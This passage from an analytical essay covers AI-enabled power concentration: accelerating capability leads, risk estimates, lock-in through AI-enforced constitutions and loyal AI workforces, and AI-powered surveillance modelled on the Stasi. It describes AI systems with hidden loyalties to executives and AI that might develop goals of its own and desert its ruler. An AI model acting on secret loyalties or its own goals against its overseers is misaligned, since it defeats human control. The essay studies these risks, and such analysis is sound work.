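Exclusive access and domination of other countries both depend on how far ahead the leader is. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (June 2026) wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. She argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a much larger gap in ability.

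Whether a company's lead widens depends on how capability grows. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months later. If the capability of both companies' systems doubles every six months, the leader's systems are always 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as capable as the rival's, so the proportional lead never grows.

Now suppose that better AI makes research faster, so that capability x grows according to

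x' = x²

where x' is the amount x gains per year. The percentage growth rate is then equal to x itself, so a system twice as capable improves at twice the percentage rate. Under this equation 1/x falls by one every year. It reaches zero at some date T, when x becomes infinite. At an earlier time t, the leader's capability is therefore 1/(T − t). A rival with a lag of L years has 1/(T + L − t), and dividing one by the other gives

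leader's advantage = 1 + L/(T − t)

The table uses a lag of 0.25 years.

| Time left until T | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage | Advantage if both double every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.01 years (under four days) | 100 | 3.8 | 26 times | 1.41 times |

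The rival keeps improving and stays exactly three months behind, but near the end the leader gains more in a few days than the rival did in the whole year.

Real growth would stop well short of infinity. The equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but training a new model can take weeks or months, so nobody could train many generations of models in the last four days. Experiments also need chips, which need factories and electricity, and the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Growth may not accelerate in this way at all.

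If the leader's progress levelled off at a capability of 100, the rival would reach the same level three months later, erasing the advantage. A lead in an accelerating race therefore gives the leader a temporary opportunity that lasts about as long as the original lag. Three months might be enough to take over a government or disable a rival's data centres, but it is a short time to build factories and an army of robots. A company whose AI is 26 times as capable, on whatever scale one uses, doesn't have 26 times as many weapons. The lead would last only if the leader used it to stop the rival from catching up.

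### An estimate of the danger

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate, dated 26 November 2026, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and is aligned.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. They are less likely because the company would have to overcome its own government, which could see the danger and would have the means to stop it.

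The figure is a considered guess with wide ranges. To reach it, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies and show others where they disagree, but it doesn't supply evidence about events that have never happened. The figure also assumes that both conditions hold. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of that would put the risk from these scenarios at about 12%, and would then have to add the risk from AI that its makers can't control.

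On the other hand, the limit of 25 people excludes many outcomes that would count as domination, such as a ruling party of 10,000 with unchecked power over 8 billion people. Rule by a group of either size would be far outside modern experience. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

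### Why power might stay dispersed

nonplus's low figure for company leaders reflects a common objection, which is that companies are much weaker than states. A government can tax a company, seize its computers and arrest its directors. Cotra's worry is that police and armies might come to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against other AI, including that same company's. If its systems were loyal to its chief executive, she writes, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents.

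Governments might also be slow to act, because political decisions would not speed up as much as technology. A parliament could easily miss the moment when a company became too strong to control.

Even if the government acts in time, the power may end up with its leader. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch would then decide what the models were trained to do. Hadshar points out that some safeguards shift the danger from one group to another. Auditors who remove every hidden loyalty would stop a company from staging a coup, but they would also remove any secret instruction a well-meaning company had added to disable its systems if a president misused them. The objection is right about companies acting alone, but it is a much weaker reason to expect power to stay dispersed.

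Competition may be a better safeguard. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading companies' public models by only months. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year and under $500 in three years. Small countries, newspapers and opposition parties could soon afford an ability that only one company can afford at first.

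This is strong evidence against a lasting monopoly on any particular level of AI. It is less informative about relative power, because the leader also benefits from falling costs and can run 13 times as many copies for the same money. An open-weight model six months behind would be enough to keep the leader in check while growth was steady, but in the accelerating example the leader would be six times as capable as that model five weeks before T. The companies may also have stronger systems than those they sell, so Cotra would require them to sell any model they use internally.

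Anyone who downloads a model still needs the chips to run a million copies of it. Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, expect new frontier models to become commodities within months and lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the scarce resources AI depends on. They note that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. If they are right, cheap models might weaken today's AI companies while leaving power concentrated among the owners of chips and data centres.

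AI may also spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its effects will unfold over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work. Slow adoption would give voters and courts time to respond, and workers would keep their bargaining power for longer.

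Slow adoption of AI would give less protection against a coup. Plotters don't need AI throughout the economy if they have it in the army and a few ministries, and a company can use its own systems for research on the day it finishes them. Governments that fear a rival may also automate their armies sooner than is prudent. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would happen quickly than to doubt the danger from exclusive access to AI.

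Almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including most rich people and most politicians, so one might expect them to unite against it. Hadshar considers this a serious objection, but replies that people may not understand what is happening until it is too late, and that the leading group could offer some opponents deals or turn the public against others. AI could also help the majority by making it much easier for millions of people to organise. Nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger.

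In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, O'Sullivan is suspicious of the whole discussion and criticises technology leaders for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Such claims can serve their interests, because a company that persuades a government that superintelligence is coming, and that only a trusted few should build it, has a strong argument for exclusive access.

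But a prediction that serves someone's interests can still be true. Much of the work on AI-enabled coups is also unflattering to the industry, since Davidson and colleagues name the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage one. O'Sullivan's point is a good reason to distrust anyone, president or chief executive, who offers their own control of AI as the answer.

None of these routes would necessarily lead to permanent rule. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes entrenchment in its definition, so a small group that disempowered the majority for only a few years would not meet it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies a similar test to gradual disempowerment. People who hand decisions to AI are still in charge if they can overrule it, replace it and change the institutions that use it. A country that automated its tax office could easily pass this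 test. A country with an automated army might still pass if several independent bodies had to approve the army's orders, but probably not if the army obeyed one person.

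## Lock-in: how a distribution of power could become permanent

For premises 3 and 4 of the argument to hold, a group that has taken power would have to want to keep it and be able to, and the forces that ended earlier regimes would have to be weaker against it. Those forces have been strong so far. The German republic that survived Kapp's coup in 1920 fell thirteen years later, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which replaced it, lasted twelve years.

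### Rulers who could change course but never will

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This definition doesn't specify for whom change must be almost impossible. Suppose a dictator commands an obedient AI army. She could hold free elections tomorrow but never will, because she is sure that any other ruler would be worse. Changing the system would be easy for her but impossible for everyone else, so it is unclear whether her rule is locked in under Ord's definition.

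*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) rejects Ord's definition for this reason and uses probabilities instead. Under its definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary forecaster who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as chance. If this forecaster expects the dictator's system to last for millions of years, it is locked in, even though the dictator could end it at any moment. Human extinction also counts as a lock-in event under this definition.

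By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, a society that has debated its values for centuries is locked in once it becomes very unlikely to change its mind, even if its citizens could still vote for something else next year. They admit that the definition doesn't distinguish this society from one that a rash decision has fixed in place. Lock-in therefore doesn't always involve domination, since these citizens have a check on power that a dictator's subjects lack.

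In a 2025 Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill uses the title phrase for effects that could easily have failed to happen, that last for a good part of civilisation's remaining time, and that predictably make the future better or worse. He thinks rulers who could change course but won't are a central case, and that any definition excluding them is too narrow. He also wants to include lasting effects that don't require anything to stay the same. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but which country had won could still matter a great deal.

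These last two definitions mostly agree, and MacAskill calls the one in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows. They differ over lasting changes that are neither good nor bad. If everyone permanently adopted the same language, that might be lock-in, but it would count as persistent path-dependence only if it affected how well the future went. The definition based on probability is the most useful for the argument about domination, because a ruler's ability to relent doesn't help her subjects if she never uses it.

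### Easy to change or easy to understand

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Manufacturers began putting CFCs in refrigerators around 1930 because the gases weren't flammable or toxic. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland didn't work out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, when the gases were already in fridges and spray cans all over the world. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987 and later phased it out almost completely. A technology can therefore still be controlled after it has become widespread, though Collingridge's dilemma makes this difficult.

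Getting rid of CFCs was possible because chemical companies found substitutes and governments could order them to switch. A government might not be able to order a commander to give up an automated army, because the commander could resist with the army itself rather than with lobbyists. Timing also makes consent harder to obtain. An early vote on a transformative technology would be badly informed, and a late one might come after voters had lost any way to enforce the result.

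### What has ended regimes so far

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of instability in past states: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion at home. They think each could become much weaker.

Foreigners can bring down a regime by conquering it, as the Spanish and their local allies did to the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Their existence alone can also put pressure on a regime to change. Japan had almost entirely given up guns, but its government decided it needed them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government, or an alliance too strong for anyone to challenge, would face neither kind of pressure. No world government has ever existed,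 but Finnveden and colleagues point out that until recently nobody had the technology to run one, so its absence from history is weak evidence that it can't happen.

New technology has changed who holds power and what people believe. Farming, for example, drew people into larger, denser settlements, which favoured hierarchy over the more equal customs of earlier groups. Technology would stop causing such changes once people had invented everything important, which could take a very long time, but Finnveden and colleagues think its effect could weaken much sooner. An invention upsets the balance of power mainly when rivals are close in strength. If one side has a thousand times as many machines and can copy any invention it sees, a new weapon is unlikely to save the other. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about hacking, because a very centralised world might have a single weakness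 that an attacker could exploit everywhere at once.

Rebellions succeed in two ways. Sometimes the regime's soldiers join in or stand aside, as the Soviet special forces did in 1991. This couldn't happen if machines that reliably obeyed replaced the soldiers. Sometimes rebels win even though the soldiers stay loyal, but that would become very hard if the regime were far stronger than the population and could watch for plots.

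That leaves ageing and death, the cause for which there is the most evidence and the most disagreement.

### When dictators die

While Nikita Khrushchev still ruled the Soviet Union, the political scientist Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that in a personal dictatorship "some day there will be a succession crisis". Rush argued that people start to act differently long before the crisis because they know it is coming. Khrushchev's crisis came in 1964, when his colleagues removed him.

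Caplan thinks succession is the main reason why totalitarian regimes have not lasted. His post *What the Future Holds*, which quotes from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), notes that Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he had and that Deng Xiaoping began to free China's economy after Mao's death. To keep up with free neighbours, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn may destroy their belief in the system. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and any movement towards world government. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never aged.

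Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford who disagreed with him, fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders and estimated that ending ageing would extend the average dictator's time in power by only about four years, from around twelve. Most dictators lose power to the people around them, and relatively few rule until they die of old age.

Studies of what happens after a dictator's death also seem to favour Sandberg. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 cases of dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of these cases, compared with 43% when a dictator left in another way. The political science website Good Authority reports that coups occurred in 6% of cases in the year a dictator died in office, compared with 32% when dictators left by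 other means. A scholar of personal dictatorships told Meduza (2023) that death becomes the main way such rulers leave once they have been in office for 20 years, as Vladimir Putin has. The scholar added that even these regimes survive the leader's death about 80% of the time.

The comparison makes death look more stabilising than it is. A dictator who dies in office was usually secure enough to stay there until he died, whereas a coup or a civil war is often part of a regime's collapse. A regime can also survive while its policies change completely. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin died, and the Chinese party still rules 50 years after Mao, so a count of surviving regimes would miss the changes Caplan has in mind. For people subject to unchecked power, though, the regime's survival matters most. Ordinary Russians were much safer under Khrushchev than under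 Stalin, but they were no better able to remove him.

Sandberg's estimate also applies to a world in which only ageing ends. Suppose a dictator has an 8% chance each year of losing power to rivals, crowds or foreign armies and a 2% chance of dying of old age. His total risk is 10% a year, so he rules for ten years on average. Ending ageing would raise that to twelve and a half years. If an obedient army of machines protected him from everyone else but he still aged, he would rule for 50 years on average. If both risks disappeared, nothing in this example would remove him. Ending ageing therefore prolongs a dictator's rule far more when he is already safe from being overthrown.

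Autocracy can also outlast any particular autocrat. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, which covers 280 autocratic regimes, found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. People can therefore live under domination for generations even if no ruler or ruling group lasts. How long regimes last varies widely. Political Violence at Glance's *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* describes a dataset of more than 2,000 regimes since the French Revolution. It includes the Sultanate of Oman, which has survived for centuries, and Bolivia, which has had 43 regime changes since 1825, or one every four and a half years.

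Dictators already seem to be getting better at holding on to power. Their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup finds that the best explanations are longer lives and a lower risk of removal, rather than dictators taking power at an older age.

### A constitution with an AI to enforce it

Written constitutions change partly because people other than their authors have to interpret them. The original US Constitution has about 4,500 words, and its framers can't explain how they would have applied it to wiretaps. MacAskill, following Finnveden and colleagues, describes how a dominant government could use AI to prevent this kind of change.

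1. Engineers train an AI system to understand a constitution, however complicated, and give it the goal of enforcing that constitution.
2. The government designs every military and police machine to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building machines that don't, and to consult the AI whenever the rules are unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single fire or attack can destroy them all.
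4. It regularly starts up an original copy to check that the working systems, which have been learning on the job, still have the goals they began with.

MacAskill compares this last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle a case instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. The constitution could protect free elections, or it could require everyone to obey one family. A country could do this at home without dominating the world. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could inspect the other's machines closely enough to be sure what they would do.

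Keeping the copies accurate is the easy part. Suppose there is a 1% chance that any stored bit, a single 0 or 1, is wrong by the time someone checks it. With three copies, the computer goes with the majority, which is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. Two particular copies can both be wrong while the third is right in three ways, so the chance of an error is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

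With five copies, at least three have to be wrong:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001, or 0.001%

An AI system might contain a trillion bits, so even with five copies, about 10 million bits would be wrong. But each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold, and with 19 copies the chance that any bit in the system was wrong would be less than one in a thousand. Real error-correcting codes need far less storage than this. After each check, the computer can replace the faulty copies with good ones and start again.

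The calculations assume that errors happen independently. Keeping the copies on different continents makes this assumption reasonable for floods and faulty chips, but it does not protect against a mistake in the original, which every copy would preserve.

### Drift

Perfect storage doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, because an AI that enforces rules in a changing world has to learn. In people, learning sometimes changes values as well as beliefs. If an AI's goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as human goals seem to be, learning might gradually change them too.

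The crudest way to keep AI workers loyal is to limit how long they can learn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. That might work well for prison guards, but it would work badly for an engineer who needed years of experience with a particular reactor.

For decisions that need more knowledge, Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking a stored judge. A regime founded in 2040 might want to know in 2540 whether its ban on certain weapons covers a new device. A copy of the judge from 2040 can't have drifted since then, because it wasn't running. But somebody has to explain the device to it, and a slanted explanation could produce a slanted ruling. The regime could therefore wake many copies, give them different accounts of the facts in different orders, and let them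 discuss the case before they vote. If the verdict depended on the order in which the copies heard the arguments, the regime would know that something had gone wrong. Copies that had learned little could also question those that had learned a lot, and object if the better-informed copies now wanted something the less-informed ones would never have accepted.

Voting among copies can correct random drift, just as it corrects random faults in bits, but it fails when most copies change in the same way, as they would if one argument persuaded them all. Finnveden and colleagues think a very cautious regime could keep its machines away from such arguments, and in the extreme could stop philosophy or even all technological progress. They don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that a regime could eliminate any internal source it wanted to.

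A regime that stopped its machines from learning would fall behind any rival that let them learn, so only a regime without serious rivals could use the safest methods.

### Long lives and designed successors

A ruler could also keep power by staying alive rather than relying on a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI that closely imitated him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks that regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

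Copies of Stalin might not have reliably preserved his regime. Finnveden and colleagues note that people's goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues shot, and he might not have trusted copies of himself either. An AI designed to care only about the regime would be more dependable than a copy of its founder.

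Rulers who were willing to die could design their successors, whether AI systems or the made-to-order descendants that C. S. Lewis worried about. MacAskill thinks the population of a future dictatorship would probably support it, because its rulers would have designed people to do so. Such a regime would still dominate its citizens, but it wouldn't need secret police because none of them would mind.

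Lock-in could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die and a generation grows up with the new ideas. If morality improves in the same way, parents who made sure their children shared all their moral views would stop that improvement, even if they all meant well.

Adults might also make their own values permanent. Someone who could edit his own preferences might give himself a desire to obey a religious teacher and a desire to keep obeying him. The second desire would lead him to refuse any later offer to remove either one. If people like that held power and didn't age, their early choices could shape everything that came after.

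### When defence is easier than attack

A distribution of power could become permanent even if nobody ruled the world. In a defence-dominant world, holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles gave defenders that kind of advantage in medieval Europe until gunpowder artillery could knock them down. Every such advantage has been temporary so far. But if one lasted until there were no important weapons left to invent, whoever held a territory at that point could keep it.

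AI might strengthen defenders in another way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI could let a country commit irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt the country too. A potential attacker would then have no reason to hope that the country's leaders would decide not to retaliate.

MacAskill thinks a lasting advantage is most likely to arise in space, if settled star systems turn out to be very hard to conquer. The first division of the stars could then remain largely unchanged. If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would hold most of the resources for good, and if governments auctioned the stars, the richest would. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that sending a small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and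 to the galaxies beyond, would take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *Liberalism Forever* that first owners seldom stay dominant. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once looked unbeatable, and neither dominates its market today. Owners trade, other people invent substitutes, and a democratic government can break up a company that grows too strong. This is good reason to expect wealth to change hands in a society with working courts. But the US government could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because it was much stronger than the company. Nobody could do the same to the owner of a star system that no fleet could capture, unless the owner had agreed in advance to rules that others could enforce.

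### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need any of these tools on the day it took power. MacAskill describes rulers who can expect to hold power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A similar term from medicine, "longevity escape velocity", describes people staying alive because treatments improve faster than they age.

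Whether such rulers would last depends on how quickly their risk falls. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and the chance halves in each later one. The probability that they never lose it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

If the risk stays at 10%, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × …, which tends to zero. The table also includes a risk that keeps falling, but more slowly.

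| Periods | Risk stays at 10% | Risk falls slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, …) | Risk halves (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 63% | 81% |
| 1 million | practically 0% | 24% | 81% |

If rulers' risk of losing power halves each period, all the future risks add up to only 20%, and most of the danger comes in the first few periods. If the risk falls too slowly, the total grows without limit, and the rulers will eventually lose power even though they keep getting safer. Rulers can therefore hold power permanently only if their risk falls fast enough, and opponents have by far their best chance at the beginning.

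In MacAskill's example the periods also get longer. If the risk stayed at 10% per period while each period was twice as long as the one before, the rulers would be certain to fall eventually, but they would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. Similarly, a regime that got its risk down to one in a million a year, but no lower, would have an even chance of lasting almost 700,000 years, which its subjects would have no reason to distinguish from permanent rule.

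Rulers could become entrenched without planning to. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring so many dangers, such as cheap biological weapons, that governments would have good reasons to tighten their control for a while. Those controls could then help them stay in power longer. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI made wars and upheavals happen many times faster, people in power might need a very stable system just to survive their natural lifetimes. A society could pass the point of no return decades before the technology for permanent rule existed.

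### Possible is not the same as likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lasting lock-in is feasible but say little about whether anyone would choose it. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if its rulers wanted that. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime willing to give up growth and new technology could manage that without solving the harder problems. They also accept that perhaps hardly anyone would want to build an institution they couldn't change later. For example, a dictator who put a stored copy of her younger self in charge of the army would give up power to it. MacAskill goes further and expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover.

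80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says it would be difficult for a totalitarian regime to make its rule permanent. The regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, domestic resistance and social change.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that lock-in would get that far. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* relies on a dominant institution, meaning a state, company or alliance with uncontested military and economic superiority, and they point out that none has ever existed. They think the important question is how one could arise, which depends more on politics than on technology. Elections and the separation of powers exist to stop anyone from becoming that strong, and groups that disagree about values would have little reason to set up a permanent authority over themselves. This reasoning is convincing about lock-in by agreement,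 but less so about a coup, which doesn't need the agreement of most of the people it affects. MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution could also operate inside one country that never dominated the rest.

They also suggest that AI systems might have goals of their own. A ruler would have to bargain with his machines as earlier rulers bargained with their generals, and machines that owned little might even want the same redistribution of wealth as poor people. That would make the ruler less secure. But if the machines deserted him, ordinary people would be at the mercy of the machines, and premise 2 covers that case too.

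In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) thinks writers on lock-in overstate the importance of immortality. He notes that firms, cities and nations don't have to die, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it "rots". He also sees no reason why immortal beings should stop competing with one another, and doubts that one group will gain a large enough lead to take over the world. Even if one did, he expects it to meet aliens within about a billion years, though people could live under its rule until then.

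Software rots mostly because the systems around it change and nobody updates it to match. A regime could keep those systems the same, but it would stagnate. If it had rivals, it would then risk being overtaken, which is why competition is Hanson's strongest point.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, agrees that competition is the hardest obstacle to remove. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he counts lock-in among the weak points of his case and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He expects technology to reduce most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited knowledge of what is going on, but sees no particular reason why it would stop societies from attacking each other. Competition might still end if one country gained a huge lead, if the great powers divided up the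 galaxy and kept to the deal, or if defence turned out to be much easier than attack.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists very similar conditions that could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong defensive advantage. But Assadi worries that none of them will hold. Competition would then push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as it did when farming spread. Karnofsky thinks the result could be quite predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings ending up with most of the galaxy. On the definition based on probability, that would count as lock-in even without a ruler. Continued competition would make it harder for any one group to rule forever, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in.

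Karnofsky also points out that the longer a society lasts, the more likely it is to end up locked in, because it has to avoid lock-in again every century and choosing it once may be permanent. If the chance of lock-in were 1% per century, an open society would have about a 37% chance of still being open after 100 centuries. It would be much more likely to stay open if the chance kept halving, as with the dictator's risk of losing power, but reducing the chance that fast might require some rules that no later majority could repeal.

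## Surveillance as a means of staying in power

New rulers are most at risk in their first years in power, and one way to survive those years is to watch everyone who might join a revolt. Secret police have always done this, but they needed huge numbers of officers and informers. AI could do much of that work at a small fraction of the cost.

### How watching people prevents a revolt

Nearly everyone in a country may want a new government and still not protest. Ten protesters will probably go to prison, while a million may bring the government down, so each person's decision depends on how many others she expects to join her. The economist Timur Kuran published a similar theory of revolutions in 1989, a few months before communist governments fell across Eastern Europe.

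Suppose 100 people all dislike their government but differ in courage. The bravest will protest alone, the second-bravest will join once one person is protesting, the third once two are, and so on up to the most timid, who will join only once the other 99 have. If nobody interferes, they will join one by one until all 100 are protesting.

Now suppose the police can arrest one person beforehand. If they pick the bravest, nobody protests. If they pick the tenth-bravest, the protest stops at nine, because the next person needs to see ten. If they know nothing and arrest someone at random, the protest reaches about 50 people on average. Real people's courage isn't so evenly spaced, and a single arrest rarely stops a movement. But the police can achieve far more with the same number of arrests if they know in advance who the organisers are.

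Surveillance also affects people whom the police never arrest. A woman who opposes the government but suspects that a colleague might report her will praise it at work, which Kuran called preference falsification. Her colleagues will conclude that she means it. Everyone there might be ready to revolt without knowing that the others are too. Four months after the Berlin Wall fell, the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution, and 76% said that it had totally surprised them.

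Protests can grow very fast once people find out how many others agree with them. Perhaps 20,000 people marched in Leipzig on 2 October 1989. A week later about 70,000 marched, and the police did not shoot. The following Monday there were more than 100,000.

Rulers who know who their opponents are can also leave everyone else alone. Suppose a town of 10,000 has 100 dissidents. If the police arrest 100 people at random, everyone runs a 1% risk, so nobody gains by keeping quiet. Now suppose the police buy software that flags 90% of the dissidents and 5% of everyone else, which comes to 90 dissidents and 495 loyal citizens. If they arrest 100 of these 585 people at random, about 85 of the prisoners will be loyal. But a dissident's risk of arrest is about 15%, 18 times that of a loyal citizen, so people now have a reason to keep quiet.

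Surveillance software can deter people even when it is grossly unfair. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and continuously looks for behaviour that might signal unrest. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), the authorities sometimes act on its results even when these are only uncertain probabilities.

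### What dictators cannot find out

Fear of speaking openly keeps rulers from knowing what their people think. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from their praise, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma.

In June 1953, building workers in East Berlin went on strike against an order to do 10% more work for the same pay. Within two days the strikes had spread across East Germany. The secret police, the Stasi, had not warned the ruling party, which survived only because of Soviet tanks. *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader on the Stasi from Germany's federal archive, explains that a state which punishes disagreement can't get reliable information, because people hide what they think. The Stasi responded to the strikes by sending informers to listen at pub tables and family parties. It also began to report continuously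 to the party's leaders on everything from barns burned by angry farmers to jokes about the leaders.

By 1989 the Stasi knew far more about East Germans than it had in 1953, but this did not save the regime. Its officers were heavily armed, yet they did not resist when the Wall opened or when protesters occupied their offices. One account describes growing frustration among them during the 1980s. The country was in decline, their superiors were too worried about its image to let them treat opponents as harshly as before, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in Moscow had undermined their idea of who the enemy was. Soviet tanks, which had put down the 1953 uprising, stayed in their barracks. The regime had too few people willing to act on the information it had collected, and obedient machines could make up for such a shortage.

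AI could keep a dictator better informed. It can read private messages, in which people are franker than with officials, and it can report to him directly, without subordinates who leave out the bad news. But Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could instead leave him less informed. A model trained on what frightened people write may reproduce the official line, and a ruler who relies on it will then be reading his own propaganda. People who know that a machine reads their messages will also write more carefully.

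How much this matters depends on what the ruler wants to know. To learn whether farmers will accept a new tax, he needs honest opinions, and AI may well mislead him. But to stop a revolt, he only has to notice people organising one, and they can hardly do that without meeting or sending messages. AI could therefore keep a badly informed ruler in power, and his mistakes might even last longer because nobody could remove him for making them.

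### The Stasi's workforce and the price of a model

BStU, the archive of the Stasi's files, puts its workforce in the late 1980s at 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers. East Germany had about 16.4 million inhabitants, so

16,400,000 ÷ 91,015 ≈ 180 inhabitants per employee

16,400,000 ÷ 189,000 ≈ 87 inhabitants per informer

The Soviet KGB had about one employee for every 600 inhabitants. If the United States had as many full-time secret police per inhabitant as East Germany did, it would have about 1.9 million.

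An organisation this large was expensive, and it had to watch its own members. The Stasi suspected job applicants of being enemy spies and forbade its employees personal contacts in the West. As late as 1981, East Germany executed a Stasi employee for attempted espionage. After 1983 the Stasi could hardly grow because the state was running out of money. Informers mostly helped because they believed in the cause, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so the system also depended on enough people continuing to believe.

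Some of the Stasi's employees had jobs other than spying, such as checking passports or working in the shop on the housing estate where the party's leaders lived. The department that inspected the post, which had 2,192 officers in October 1989, is therefore a fairer comparison with AI than the Stasi's whole staff. Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, describes how the department worked. Officers in postal uniforms sat in hidden rooms at the 15 main sorting offices and checked envelopes against lists of names and addresses. Couriers took suspicious letters to Stasi buildings, where officers steamed them open, copied them and resealed them, usually within twelve hours. The department also kept an index of who wrote to whom.

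Suppose each of these officers could read 200 letters a day, which is generous given all the steaming. Together they would read

2,192 × 200 = 438,400 letters a day

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI searched a slightly larger collection, half a million emails from the energy company Enron. With the cheapest services, this cost roughly $60 to $100. A day's reading for more than 2,000 officers would therefore cost less than $100.

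Human officers could read only a small share of what people wrote, but a model could read all of it. If every East German had sent 20 messages a day, each as long as an average Enron email, the cost would have been

16.4 million × 20 = 328 million messages a day

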